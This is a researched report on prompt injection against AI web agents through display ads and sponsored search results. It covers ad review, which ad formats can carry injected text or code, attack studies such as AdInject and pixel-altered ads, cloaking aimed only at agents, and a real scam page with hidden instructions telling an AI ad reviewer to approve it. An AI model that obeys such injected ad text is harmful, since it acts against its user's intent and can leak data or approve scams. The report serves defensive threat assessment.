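# Display ads and sponsored search results as carriers of prompt injection

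## How ads reach a page and how web agents read it

In prompt injection through advertising, an attacker buys an ad and words it so that a language model reading the page will do something its user never asked for. The targets are web agents, systems in which a language model reads web pages and clicks, types or navigates to complete a user's task, such as booking a flight or filling a shopping basket. Attackers have for years used paid ads to deliver malware, phishing or fraud to human visitors, a practice called malvertising. Ads appeal to both kinds of attacker because they are one of the few things a stranger can put on a newspaper's or a retailer's website without asking the people who run it. Whether the method works on agents depends on how ad space is filled and on how software turns a page into input for a model, two processes that have little to do with each other.

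### From advertiser to ad slot

Suppose a company that sells walking boots wants to advertise on a news site. It prepares a creative, which is the text, image or code to be displayed, and chooses a landing page, which opens when someone clicks the ad. It loads both into a buying platform, which is software for bidding on ad space across many sites at once, and sets a budget, an audience and a price. The news site, known as the publisher, has an ad slot in its page, an area that it sells and a third party fills. While the page loads for a reader, a program called the publisher's ad server decides what goes into each slot. It either fills the slot with an ad that the publisher sold directly or offers it to an ad exchange, an automated market that collects bids from buying platforms and picks a winner. If the boot company wins, the reader's browser fetches its creative, often into a cross-origin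 frame, which is a small page from a different site embedded in the news page.

These intermediaries are distinct businesses, even where one company owns several of them. When the United States and eight states sued Google under antitrust law in January 2023, they treated publisher ad servers, ad exchanges and advertiser ad networks as three markets, according to the court opinion on FindLaw.

The news site therefore did not choose the ad for boots, and the next reader may see a different one, because Google runs a new auction each time someone searches or visits a site that shows ads. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a study of how attackers might plant text in AI training data, covered more than 30 networks and exchanges that work this way. According to the study, anyone who can buy space through them can put content on participating publishers'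 pages without the publishers' direct approval. The study excluded banners that a publisher sells itself, sponsored articles and affiliate links, because the site owner keeps real control over those.

### Who sees the creative first

Before an ad enters the auction, it goes through ad review, in which the ad network runs automated and human checks on the advertiser, creative and landing page. According to Google's *About the ad review process*, Google's review starts automatically when an advertiser creates or edits an ad. It covers the headline, description, keywords, destination, images and video, and usually ends within one business day.

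Exchanges differ in the review they add. According to Google's *Creative approval process for ad exchanges*, staff at Microsoft Monetize, Microsoft's exchange, must look at every creative before it can run, and they promise an answer within 24 hours. Google Ad Manager, which publishers use to sell space on Google's exchange, requires a creative to meet its policies before it can bid, and may send it to a human reviewer at any time while it is running. Some exchanges have no review of their own. Google's *Check the status of creatives* says that approval from Display & Video 360, Google's buying platform, lets a creative run on those exchanges too.

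Publishers are the last to review ads, and they mostly do so after the ads have run. Google's *Review ads in the Ad review center* describes a tool for looking through exchange ads that have already appeared on a publisher's site. New ads keep running while marked "Unreviewed". Blocking an ad can take up to 24 hours to work, and Google advises publishers to block sparingly because each blocked ad means one fewer bidder. Google acknowledges in *Monitor and manage ad exchange ads in the Ad review center* that its own screening does not catch every bad ad.

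Publishers have some control in advance. Google's *About Protections* says they can block particular advertisers and buyers, subject categories, kinds of ad behaviour, and ads that link to given addresses. These ads run unless the publisher blocks them, while ads in a shorter list of categories, including alcohol and gambling, run only if the publisher opts in. These rules filter ads by type and name, without anyone reading the wording of a particular creative. A publisher can ask Google to hold every unreviewed creative until a person approves it, but the feature is in beta, and Google intends it for publishers whose staff or contractors often review hundreds or thousands of creatives a day. Xandr, a Microsoft ad business, has a looser default. Its publishers can approve creatives case by case, but Microsoft's *creative approval implementation* warns that if a publisher sets up no default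 ad profile, all creatives can run on its domains.

So the safe assumption, for someone assessing an agent, is that nobody at the reputable site has read the ad before the agent does.

### From keyword to results page

A sponsored result is a paid entry in a list of search results, and it reaches the page by a shorter route than a display ad. The advertiser writes a headline and description, names a landing page, and bids on keywords, setting the most it will pay for one click. Google's *The ad auction* gives the example of a search for "pizza delivery". Google finds the ads whose keywords match the phrase closely enough and discards the ineligible ones, such as ads for another country or ads that failed review. It then drops ads whose Ad Rank score is too low and orders the rest by that score. A high bid alone does not secure the top place, because Ad Rank also depends on the quality of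 the ad and its landing page, the strength of the competition, and the context of the search, including the searcher's location, device and time of day.

On its own results page, Google reviews the ads, runs the auction and publishes the results, so there is no separate publisher to check the ads, though publishers mostly do this only after an ad has appeared. Search advertisers also know more about their audience, because a keyword selects people or agents by what they have just searched for. An advertiser who buys a banner on a news site often has to guess what a visitor wants from the content around the ad.

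### What the agent receives

A web agent repeats three steps until its task ends. Software around the model captures the current state of the page, the model chooses an action, and the software carries out that action in a browser. The input the model receives at each step is called the observation. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents against an adaptive attacker, the observation consists of the user's task, the page's address, the previous action, a text description of the page and a screenshot of the visible part. The model can choose from ten types of action, including clicking, typing, scrolling, moving within the site and declaring the task finished.

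The model gets all its information about the page from the observation. A person watching the same browser window may see an ad that the observation leaves out, or overlook text that it includes.

The most direct way to build an observation is to give the model the page's text or HTML source. This works for simple pages but becomes unwieldy for others. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) shows a single form field for a parcel's weight that takes up over 100 lines of HTML. Many agents therefore use the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers and other assistive software. It lists each element with its role (heading, link, text field), label and state. In the tree, the weight field takes up only a few lines. Each element also has a reference, so the model can ask to click on element 7 or type into element 12.

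The third option is a screenshot. The model sees the page as a picture and names an element or a position on the screen to click. In a variant called Set-of-Marks, the software draws numbered marks over the buttons, links and fields in the screenshot before the model sees it. Agents often combine a screenshot with the tree, as those in *ANGLER*'s experiments do.

*TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, shows one wiki home page in three of these forms. The HTML wraps the word "HomePage" in layers of tags and attributes, the accessibility tree reduces it to a heading and a clickable link, and the screenshot shows the page as a human visitor would see it. An ad goes through the same conversions, and some preserve more of it than others. A banner that is a single image appears in the screenshot, but the tree may contain only a short label for it. Frames complicate this further. *Machine-Readable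 Ads* (2025), a study of how browser agents handle ordinary advertising, found that success depended less on visual appeal than on machine-readable structure. Material far down the page was effectively invisible to agents that relied on page structure, unless their instructions forced them to scroll.

### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions placed in content that an agent reads, written to make the agent act against its user's intent. It is indirect because the attacker leaves the instructions where the agent will come across them instead of addressing it in conversation. The attack exploits a basic weakness in how language models process text. According to Google's documentation for Chrome developers (2026), models treat instructions and data alike as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The model therefore has to determine whether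 the user's request or the page's contents have authority.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a harmless demonstration. The firm's researchers posted a note on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for any AI assistant to answer from a made-up background document in which Yuri Gagarin walked on the moon. An agent that read the note then claimed that Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The researchers used similar notes to get agents to leak the contents of chats and of websites where the user had logged in.

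An injection can deceive an agent instead of giving it an order. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ads as a way of attacking web agents. The ads were designed mainly to make the agent see clicking them as a necessary step in its own task. A filter trained to spot commands could plausibly miss this kind of injection.

OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

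### What a trusted domain guarantees

A common precaution is to let an agent visit only domains on an approved list. This keeps the agent off sites that an attacker runs, but it checks only the page's address, so third parties can still reach the agent by buying space on approved sites. An agent confined to one well-known newspaper still loads that newspaper's ads. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names three places where injections can appear: malicious sites, third-party content in frames, and user-generated content such as reviews. The last two occur on sites whose owners are honest.

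The rule still offers some protection, because the agent cannot follow an ad's link to a domain that is not on the list. The attacker is then limited to the few words in the ad slot and the actions the agent can take on the approved site. The agents in *ANGLER* work under a similar restriction, since they cannot leave the website their task concerns.

Buying an ad falls somewhere between the two more familiar ways of reaching an agent, which are owning a page and posting on someone else's. An attacker who owns a page controls every word and script on it but has to get the agent to visit. Trail of Bits built such a page, and when a user asked an agent to summarise it, the agent silently logged the user into an account the attacker controlled. A comment or message sits on a site the user already visits and costs nothing to post, but the site's moderators can delete it, and it reaches only the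 agents that open that thread or, in a case Trail of Bits staged on Instagram, that inbox. An ad costs money, has to pass review and leaves little room for text; Wang and colleagues assume static text, images and a link, with no code. But it can appear on many sites at once, including sites where visitors cannot post, and the attacker keeps full control of the landing page behind the link. The buyer can't be sure which agent will see the ad or on which page. Parker groups ads with social-media posts as "broad-reach vectors" and says that Chrome prioritises defences against both in its automated attack testing.

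### Five conditions for harm

A malicious ad harms an agent's user only if all of the following hold.

1. The attacker can buy the space, with an account, a budget and an ad format that has room for the message.
2. The ad network approves the ad, and the ad stays up long enough to run on a site that the agent visits.
3. The ad's content reaches the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* supplies a case where this fails: ads did not survive the scraping that turns web pages into training data, however visible they were to human readers. The finding does not transfer to an agent that drives a live browser, but it shows that being on the page and being in the input are separate matters.
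4. The model acts on the content, by clicking the ad, say, or by changing its answer.
5. The action has consequences. A click on its own costs the user a few seconds and may cost the attacker the price of a click. What follows depends on the agent's powers, and Trail of Bits found that current agentic browsers automatically reuse the user's login cookies.

Written as probabilities, each one conditional on those before it, the conditions multiply:

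P(harm) = P(bought) × P(approved) × P(delivered) × P(acted on) × P(consequential)

Wang and colleagues served ads in formats modelled on Google's from their own simple ad server, which guaranteed the first two conditions. They counted a click as success, reasoning that the attacker controls everything the agent sees afterwards. Even a very high success rate in this setup therefore bears mainly on the fourth factor and doesn't measure the chance that an agent on the open web comes to harm.

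Even a small product of these factors can matter, because an ad runs many times. For example, if a hypothetical one in 10,000 showings to an agent led to harm, a campaign that reached agents a million times would produce a hundred victims. Agent operators can measure the last three factors on their own systems, but for the first two they have to rely on evidence about the ad industry, which is much the same for any agent.

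## Define what an attacker can buy

How much of a page an advertiser controls depends mostly on the ad format it buys. Some formats provide a few short text fields and leave the design to the ad network. Others accept a finished image or a small web page with working code. This section uses Google's formats as the reference because Google publishes exact limits for them. In all of these formats, the advertiser chooses the landing page.

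### Formats that Google lays out

The usual text ad on Google's results page is the responsive search ad. According to Google's *About responsive search ads*, the advertiser enters 3 to 15 headlines of up to 30 characters each and 2 to 4 descriptions of up to 90 characters each. Google tries these in different combinations and orders and learns which do best for which searches. At most three headlines appear in the usual place above the body text. Google may also move a headline into the description, turn spare headlines into extra links, or shorten text with an ellipsis.

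The attacker therefore writes every word without knowing which words will appear together. A two-part instruction could appear in reverse order or without its second half. Pinning, a setting that ties a line to a fixed position, removes much of this uncertainty. Google advises most advertisers against it because it leaves fewer combinations to test.

Responsive display ads work similarly on other people's sites. According to Google's *Create a responsive display ad*, the advertiser supplies up to five short headlines of 30 characters, a long headline of 90, up to five descriptions, a business name and some images, which Google combines into thousands of possible layouts. Google's *Manage your responsive display ads* says each description can run to 90 characters and the long headline sometimes appears without a description. The advertiser has to pick the button's wording from a drop-down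 menu, which matters for any attack that relies on a misleading button.

Native ads imitate the content around them, such as a sponsored card in a news feed. Google Ads offers them as an option within responsive display ads, with the same limits on headlines and descriptions and a 25-character limit on the business name. They blend in best, but the buyer has little control over how they look. Google's *About advanced format options for responsive display ads* warns that Google may resize or crop native images. It also describes optional enhancements that lay text and logos over images, sharpen or extend pictures with AI, and occasionally drop descriptions.

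### Formats that the advertiser lays out

Advertisers can upload finished display ads, which gives them "complete control of the creatives" but fewer places to run them, according to Google's *About uploading your own display ads*. The simplest kind is a GIF, JPG or PNG file. Google's *Uploaded display ads specifications* limits these files to 150 KB and to listed sizes, such as 300 × 250 or 728 × 90 pixels. The text is part of the image, so no character limit applies. A GIF can also show different text in successive frames, for up to 30 seconds.

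HTML5 ads are small web pages. The advertiser chooses the layout of text, pictures and buttons, and uploads the ad as a ZIP archive of up to 40 files and 600 KB, which can include JavaScript. With few exceptions, the code may refer only to files in the archive. However, a dynamic HTML5 ad takes its text and images from a data feed, so the ad changes whenever the feed does.

Google restricts HTML5 ads to established accounts, but its page gives two spending thresholds without reconciling them. The listed minimum requirements are an account more than 90 days old, more than $9,000 in lifetime spending and a good record of following policy. The page then says Google may approve an application from an account with more than $1,000 in spending and good payment and policy records.

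Google directs advertisers who don't qualify for HTML5 to AMPHTML, a restricted form of HTML built from an approved set of components. An AMPHTML ad may contain one HTML document and up to 39 media files, again within 600 KB. This option is notable for an attacker with a new account because it allows real page text of almost any length without the spending requirement. The attacker loses some control over clicks, because the whole ad has to be a single clickable area.

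A third-party tag gives the advertiser more control than any uploaded file. DPG Ad Manager's *Bulk Upload template for 3rd Party Tags* defines it as a snippet of JavaScript or HTML that another company's ad server generates. The buying platform stores the snippet, and the ad stays on the other company's server. According to Google's *Third-party display tags*, a tag in Display & Video 360 can contain up to 8,192 characters, and the ad can expand beyond its original rectangle if the advertiser configures it to.

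Smaller platforms are stricter about tags. Choozle must review a customer's third-party creatives before it switches the feature on, according to its *uploading and managing third party ad tags*. RollWorks' *Third-Party Ads Guide* lists the ad servers whose tags RollWorks supports and forbids destination addresses that redirect. An attacker would therefore usually need accounts with both a recognised ad server and the buying platform.

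When the publisher loads an ad in a cross-origin frame, the ad's code has less power than code in the page. It can animate the ad and respond to clicks on it, but the browser prevents it from reading the article or pressing the site's buttons. If the publisher loads the ad directly into the page, these limits don't apply.

### Choosing where the ad appears

Advertisers can choose the content around a Google display ad by topic, keyword or placement, as Search Engine Land explains. Google automatically finds pages that match the topics and keywords, while the advertiser picks the placements. According to Google's *About placement targeting*, a placement can be a whole website, one page, a mobile app or an individual ad unit (a particular slot). The site has to belong to the Google Display Network, which is a weak restriction because Google's display ads reach over 3 million websites and 650,000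 apps, according to its *Best practices guide for responsive display ads*.

An attacker who knows that a company's agent checks the same trade magazine every morning can target ads to that magazine, and perhaps to the slot beside its price table, but may not win the auction for that slot.

Combining these options widens the audience. In an example from Google's *Placements*, an advertiser chooses "bikes" as a topic and "cycling" as a keyword, and the ads run on pages that match either. An advertiser who wanted only one newspaper's cycling pages would have to list them as placements.

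Buyers can also take location and device into account. A responsive search ad can vary its wording with the searcher's location. *Magnetic Ads*, Navot's study of ads that trick agents into clicking the wrong spot, says that advertisers typically know which device they are bidding on. For an agent, these signals describe the machine running the browser. If an AI company hosts the browser in its data centre, the agent may appear to be in the data centre's city rather than its user's.

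Topics, keywords and placements all select content, and none of them selects AI agents as an audience.

### What it costs

Ads are sold by auction, so prices vary by country, site, season and audience. The firmest figures are therefore the past-spending thresholds for HTML5 ads, which are $1,000 or $9,000. These would deter a casual prankster but not an organised fraud group.

For an attacker, the price of reaching people matters less than the price of reaching agents:

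cost per showing to an agent = price per 1,000 showings ÷ (1,000 × share of showings that go to agents)

At a hypothetical price of $2 per thousand showings, an attacker pays $2 for each showing that reaches an agent if one in 1,000 does, and $200 if one in 100,000 does. Careful targeting helps mainly by raising the share of showings that reach agents. A page or search phrase that agents use heavily could therefore be cheaper to attack than a popular site that few of them visit, even if each showing costs more.

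Search advertisers usually pay per click, so an injection that tries to change what the agent tells its user, without any click, would cost nothing each time the ad appears. But Google still has to choose the ad over its competitors, and it may soon lose its place if nobody clicks it.

### The attackers in four studies

Researchers have tested agents against attackers with some of these powers and, sometimes, powers that no advertiser has. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added clickable pop-ups to what agents see and named bought ad slots as one way to deliver them. Wang and colleagues used only ads. Navot drew or altered the picture inside an ad so that an agent looking for a button would find one there. *ANGLER* includes ads among five types of attack on its test websites.

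| Study | Knowledge of the user's request | Control over position | What the attacker supplies | Access to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, default | Full | Full, with exact coordinates | Pop-up text and its label in the accessibility tree | Knows how the agent's software works |
| Wang and colleagues | None | A standard ad position | Static text, images and a link | None |
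| Navot, visible version | A guess at which button the agent wants | None | The ad's pixels | Can send the model test images |
| Navot, invisible version | The same guess | None | The ad's pixels | The model's gradients and the screen resolution |
| *ANGLER* | Full, when it rewrites an attack | A choice of ad surfaces and timing | Ad text and style, and a second message after the click | The outcome of each trial |

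These attackers differ most in whether they know the user's request. Zhang and colleagues had a language model condense the request into a short phrase and put it at the top of the pop-up, which made clicking look like part of the task. Someone buying a banner on a news site couldn't do that because they wouldn't know the request. When the researchers instead used a fake virus alert or guessed the request from what was on the screen, the success rate fell by an average of 61% in relative terms.

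AdInject assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the user's request. This is sensible for banners but too strict for search ads, where the advertiser has bid on the words that the agent typed. For banners, an optimised version of AdInject tries to guess the request. It shows a model the homepage of the site where the ad will run, asks for ten tasks that visitors are likely to have, and works them into the ad's text. A buyer who chose the site as a placement could do this in advance, but one who left the choice to Google couldn't, because they wouldn't know which homepage to use.

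Zhang and colleagues assume by default that an attacker has more control over position than any ad buyer has. Their software searched the screen for free space, placed the pop-up there and gave the agent the pop-up's exact coordinates or tag number. Buying a single ad unit fixes where the ad sits in the page, but its screen coordinates still depend on the size of the agent's window and how far it has scrolled. Zhang and colleagues also tested wording that needs no coordinates, and an "ADVERTISEMENT" notice like those on real ads.

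Navot's attacker looks the weakest, since it controls only the pixels of one ad. An ordinary advertiser could easily carry out the visible version of the attack, which draws fake page elements. Navot needed fewer than five attempts per model to find an ad that worked, and anyone with a subscription could run such tests.

The invisible version requires far more from the attacker. The attacker makes tiny changes to an ordinary ad using the model's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the model's output. Computing gradients needs a copy of the model, so the method suits agents built on published or stolen models. Navot acknowledges that displaying the ad at a different resolution breaks the attack.

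Google's native layouts, which may resize or crop images, and its automatic enhancements are poorly suited to an ad that relies on tiny changes to its image. That leaves uploaded images, which Google limits to 150 KB. A 300 × 250 picture contains 225,000 bytes of colour data, so it has to shrink by about a third without losing those changes. This may be possible, but Navot altered screenshots and did not put a file through an ad network.

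*ANGLER*'s attacker is strongest in the feedback it receives. After each trial, it learns whether the agent engaged with the ad and whether the malicious goal was met, and it uses this to rewrite the next attack. It can also choose whether the ad appears after one, two or three agent steps, and place a second message on the page that opens after the click. That page is on the same website as the ad, whereas a real advertiser would have to use its own landing page.

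Real advertisers do get feedback, but it is coarser. Google reports which headlines and combinations perform well, and the attacker can watch what visitors do on its landing page. Google's testing of search ads also favours whichever combination does best. If agents made up much of the audience and clicked on one misleading combination, Google's software could promote it without the attacker's help. But the same tests include people, whose clicks would usually far outnumber those of agents.

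AdInject, by contrast, assumes too weak an attacker, one who can't interact with any agent. A real attacker could pay for the same commercial agent everyone else uses and test injections on a private page before buying any ads.

### Would AdInject's text fit in a real ad?

Wang and colleagues did not keep their wording within the character limits that Google sets for its text fields. The basic AdInject ad has a 23-character title, which fits a 30-character headline, and an 8-character button. Its main text has 154 characters, more than any single text field in a responsive ad allows.

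| Format | Longest text field | Most text in the main positions | Room for 154 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive search ad | 90 | 270, across three headlines and two descriptions | Only if split, and part may not appear |
| Responsive display ad, including native | 90 | 180, in a long headline and a description | Only if split, and part may not appear |
| Uploaded image | No text field | Whatever is legible | Yes, as part of the picture |
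| AMPHTML or HTML5 | No fixed limit | Whatever fits the slot | Yes, as page text |
| Third-party tag | No fixed limit on the ad it loads | Whatever fits the slot | Yes, as page text or a picture |

The text has to be split inside its first clause, which takes 108 characters with the comma. That puts 87 characters in one field and 66 in the next. If Google leaves out the second field, the agent sees a sentence that stops before the request for a click.

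Pinning doesn't quite solve this in search. Google says text pinned to the first two headline positions and the first description position always appears. Those three positions hold 150 characters in total, four too few. Elsewhere on the same page, Google says the second headline isn't guaranteed, which would cut the total to 120.

The optimised example is about 550 characters long, twice what a search ad can show in its main positions. An image has more room. At roughly 40 characters per line, the basic text takes up four lines of a 300 × 250 rectangle, and the optimised text nearly fills it.

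The button is a bigger obstacle than the length. AdInject uses a button falsely labeled as closing the ad, and an advertiser can't type that label into a responsive display ad. The trick needs a format that the advertiser lays out, where the button can be drawn in an image or built in HTML. AMPHTML and HTML5 fit best because the label can be real text.

The idea could still work in a responsive ad if the attacker wrote a shorter message that fits in 90 characters. But Wang and colleagues did not test a shorter version of their text, and its success rate could be quite different.

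The ad's size is more realistic, at least on smaller screens. AdInject's default ad covers about 8% of the screen. A 300 × 250 ad covers 8.1% of a 1280 × 720 window but only 3.6% of a 1920 × 1080 one. The smaller figure is close to the 4% version in the study, which agents clicked much less often. The default ad is also a pop-up, whereas a banner buyer gets a slot in the page unless the publisher sells a more intrusive format.

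In other respects AdInject restricts its attacker too much. It bans code, while Google allows JavaScript in HTML5 ads and third-party tags. An ad with code could change its text after a few seconds, or respond to a click without sending the agent to a new page. A reasonable threat model includes an attacker with a new account, 90-character fields, images and AMPHTML, and a better-funded one who also has HTML5 and third-party tags. Both can choose which site the ad appears on, and in search both know roughly what the agent asked for.

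## Check whether a malicious ad could pass review and appear on a reputable site

Ads that attack people have passed review and run on reputable sites, and Google's figures for 2025 suggest that some still do. There is much less evidence about ads that attack AI agents. A security firm has reported one attempt to get an AI ad reviewer to approve a scam, but none of the four attack studies compared above put an ad through a real network, so their success rates only measure what happens once an ad is on the page.

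### A fake virus scan on the New York Times site

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2009, some readers of the New York Times website saw a window that imitated an antivirus program. *NY Times Should Report on NY Times Ad Malware*, a post on the blog of CITP, a Princeton University policy centre, describes what one reader saw. The window showed a fake scan of the computer, reported viruses and offered a free scanner to download. It also implied that the warning came from the antivirus company the reader already used. The reader recognised the trick and clicked nothing. Other visitors saw a demand to buy antivirus software, which the Times called "more snake oil than a useful program" in an article quoted by Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blamed For New York Times Malware* (2009).

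The attackers had bought the space from the newspaper. Cluley's *Hackers bought ad space directly from New York Times* reports that they posed as the internet telephone company Vonage and persuaded the site to run ads that at first looked legitimate. They are thought to have switched to the malicious version late on the Friday, just before the weekend. Vonage had advertised on the site before, which made managers comfortable with the supposed advertiser, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers pose as internet telephony firm in New York Times ad scam*.

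The attackers came in through a direct sale, where the newspaper dealt with the buyer itself and had the most control. An outside vendor, the more obvious route, handled about half of the site's ads at the time, and the newspaper did not review those for quality or security, according to SC Magazine.

Musil (2009), in *Rogue ad hits New York Times site*, reported on the Sunday that it was not yet clear how the ads had appeared or whether someone had broken into the website. According to the Times's account in IEEE Spectrum's *New York Times Web Site Helps Accidentally Spread Malware*, reports of strange activity came in over the weekend, and the technical and advertising staff began to suspect a rogue ad. They then stopped showing the kind of ad they suspected.

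The newspaper learned of the attack because a fake virus scan that fills the screen annoys thousands of people, and some of them complain. An ad written for agents may contain nothing that would alarm a human reader, and agents don't complain to the newspaper, so the ad could plausibly run for much longer before anyone investigated.

We can't tell from a single incident in 2009 how often this happens, and ad review has changed a lot since. But the method is still relevant to agents. Zhang and colleagues tried a fake virus alert on agents, and AdInject's basic ad is also disguised as an urgent notice.

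### The stages of ad review

Google's review starts with the advertiser, who may have to prove its identity. In 2025, verified advertisers accounted for 98% of the ads seen in Australia, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. Verification makes it harder to pose as Vonage. It does less against a fraudster who passes the check with a front company, because Google can confirm who is paying and still know little about what they intend.

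By the end of 2025, Google reviewed most new responsive search ads instantly and blocked harmful content at submission. It planned to extend this to other formats during 2026, according to PPC Land. Until then, display ads go through the slower ordinary review. Google's Gemini models also check signals beyond the ad itself, such as the account's age, behavioural cues and patterns across campaigns, according to MediaPost's *Google Used AI To Help It Block 8.3B Malicious Ads*. An attacker with a new account and one strange ad therefore has to pass checks on more than the ad's wording.

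Google's ad review also covers the landing page. The reviewer relies most on the advertiser's honesty at this stage, because the page is on the advertiser's own server.

After approving an ad, Google can recheck it while it runs, and people who see it can report it. Google acted on four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Complaints worked in 2009, but they are the stage that an agent-only attack is most likely to escape.

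Attackers can try more than once. If each version of an ad had the same independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of n versions passed would be:

P(at least one approved) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each version of an ad had a hypothetical 1% chance of passing review, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who submitted a hundred versions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a run of rejected ads is likely to get the account suspended. The attacker would then need new accounts, each with its own verification and no history. The difficulty of replacing accounts probably matters more to a persistent attacker than the strictness of any one check.

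### What the enforcement figures measure

Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025, restricted another 4.8 billion and suspended more than 24.9 million advertiser accounts. It says it stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion before anyone saw them, so up to about 83 million may have run before they were removed. These figures count each ad once, however many times it ran.

For someone assessing an agent, the useful number would be the share of bad ads that Google catches:

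catch rate = bad ads removed ÷ (bad ads removed + bad ads missed)

Google can't count the bad ads it never noticed, so its catch rate is unknown. The rate was about 99% if it missed 83 million bad ads, and about 91% if it missed 830 million. The published 99% is instead the share of removed ads that Google removed early, which doesn't depend on how many bad ads went unnoticed. Elsewhere in the report, Google claims to have blocked over 99% of "policy-violating ads" before they served, a figure that would require knowing how many it missed.

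The suspension figures are just as hard to interpret. Google suspended 12.7 million accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025, according to PPC Land. Google attributes the latest fall to greater precision, and says it cut incorrect suspensions by 80%. If that means the number of incorrect suspensions, and it explains the whole fall of 14.3 million, then Google wrongly suspended about 17.9 million accounts in 2024, or 46% of the total, which seems high. The fall could also mean that Google stopped more bad ads without suspending anyone, that fewer bad advertisers tried, or that more of them got through.

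Google also breaks the removals down by policy. The largest category is abuse of the ad network, with 1.29 billion ads, and misrepresentation accounts for 421.5 million. Google separately counts 602 million ads removed under the policies most closely linked to scams. None of the 16 categories is for instructions to AI systems, but Google may still have seen such ads. It could have counted them as misrepresentation or network abuse, or they could fall outside the breakdown. The categories add up to about 5.3 billion, and some ads count in several, so at least 3 billion removals aren't in any category.

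The same report lists 480 million web pages that Google blocked or restricted. These are publishers' pages, mostly ones with sexual content. Google gives no figure for landing pages that failed review.

Wang and colleagues assume that the ad is already in place, arguing that the parties' business interests make them relatively lenient about malicious content. The argument has some merit, since Google itself reminds publishers that each blocked ad means one fewer bidder. But 8.3 billion removals in a year are hard to reconcile with a network that lets most things through. Whether AdInject's own ad would pass depends on its wording, so it can't be determined from the totals.

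### Cloaking and changes after approval

A reviewer can judge only what the advertiser's server sends them. An attacker who uses cloaking shows reviewers different content from what ordinary visitors see. The Times attackers used a simpler method, changing the ad after the newspaper had accepted it.

How much an approved ad can change depends on its format. An uploaded image stays the same, although its landing page can change at any time. Third-party tags and dynamic HTML5 ads load content from elsewhere, so approval covers only the content they loaded when they were reviewed. Malicious changes after that must be caught mainly by later checks, which need to load the same content a normal visitor would get.

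Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, warn that a malicious site could serve an injection only to particular AI agents and show harmless content to everyone else. A landing page that did this would look clean to the ad network and to any person investigating a complaint. The attacker would first have to recognise the agent's traffic, which is easier for some agents than for others. An uploaded banner can't vary its content this way, because everyone who receives it gets the same file.

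### How review might treat text written for an agent

AdInject's basic ad would probably fail a competent review under a policy against misrepresentation. Its title presents the ad as an urgent notice, its main text says the ad is blocking something the reader needs, and its button is labelled as closing the ad but opens the advertiser's page. All three would mislead a person as readily as a model. The button is the most obvious problem, because a reviewer can test it with one click. The optimised version adds guesses about the user's task but keeps the deceptive claim, so it should fail for the same reason.

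AdInject's ad relies on a false button and false urgency, which could deceive people as well as agents, so ad review has a fair chance of catching it. An attacker who removed these features to get approval might also remove what makes agents click, so AdInject's results may not hold for ads that pass review.

Explicit commands to a model, such as telling it to ignore its earlier instructions, are also easy to recognise. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections they collected from the web were direct attempts to override the model's task, and that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases. They located these injections with a list of 3,963 phrases. An ad network could easily check its text fields against a similar list.

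Their experience also shows why a phrase list isn't enough. About half of the 31,206 matches were genuine injections, and the rest were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Ads would produce fewer false alarms, since hardly any honest ads discuss the subject except those selling protection against it. The larger weakness is that the list catches only wording somebody has already thought of. It would also miss text in a banner image unless the ad network first extracted it.

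Reviewers would have the most trouble catching an ad that misleads no human reader. For example, a real hotel could run an ad with the right price and a correct link that also says travel assistants should put the hotel at the top of their list. A person would take this for an odd slogan. If an agent recommends the hotel over one that suits its user better, the ad has worked as an injection without making a false statement. Google's broad category of network abuse might cover such an ad, and Google says that Gemini has become better at understanding an ad's purpose. But a reviewer who asks whether the ad would harm a person who reads it could reasonably approve it.

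Wording meant to do more harm generally gives a reviewer more to notice, so ads that ask an agent to hand over a password or download a file should be harder to place than ads that try to sway its recommendation. But a harmless-looking ad can link to a landing page that makes the dangerous request.

### A hidden prompt aimed at an AI ad reviewer

If a language model reviews the ads, an attacker can try to inject instructions into the review. In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that tried this. *Fooling AI Agents*, which Unit 42 published on 3 March 2026, describes the case in detail.

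The page was an advertorial, an ad written to look like an article, for "military glasses". It offered a fake discount and showed invented reader comments. Clicking the discount button revealed a "Buy Now" button that led to a shop on another site.

The page's code also contained text, hidden from shoppers, that was aimed at an AI system that checks ads. The attackers disguised it as new system instructions, claimed that a compliance team had already validated the content, and told the system to approve it. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts in the page. Some used invisible text, others used encoded text or several languages, and a script added some only after the page had loaded. The attackers had labelled the methods in the code as numbered layers.

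The attackers wrote many versions of one request, which suggests that they didn't know what kind of reviewer would check the ad or which version it would read. Or they may have worked through a published list of techniques. In either case, someone running an ordinary consumer scam made the effort to write for an AI reviewer.

Unit 42 believes this is the first reported real-world injection designed to get past an AI ad review system. It calls the case a "bypass" in a section heading, which goes further than the evidence. In the text, it says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad-checking agent, and it names no ad network that reviewed the page, let alone approved it. Unit 42 rates the attempt as high severity, but it bases its ratings on what attackers intend because it has little visibility into which injections work. Its parent company, Palo Alto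 Networks, sells protection against these attacks, which is a reason to separate Unit 42's observations from its language about "weaponized" injections.

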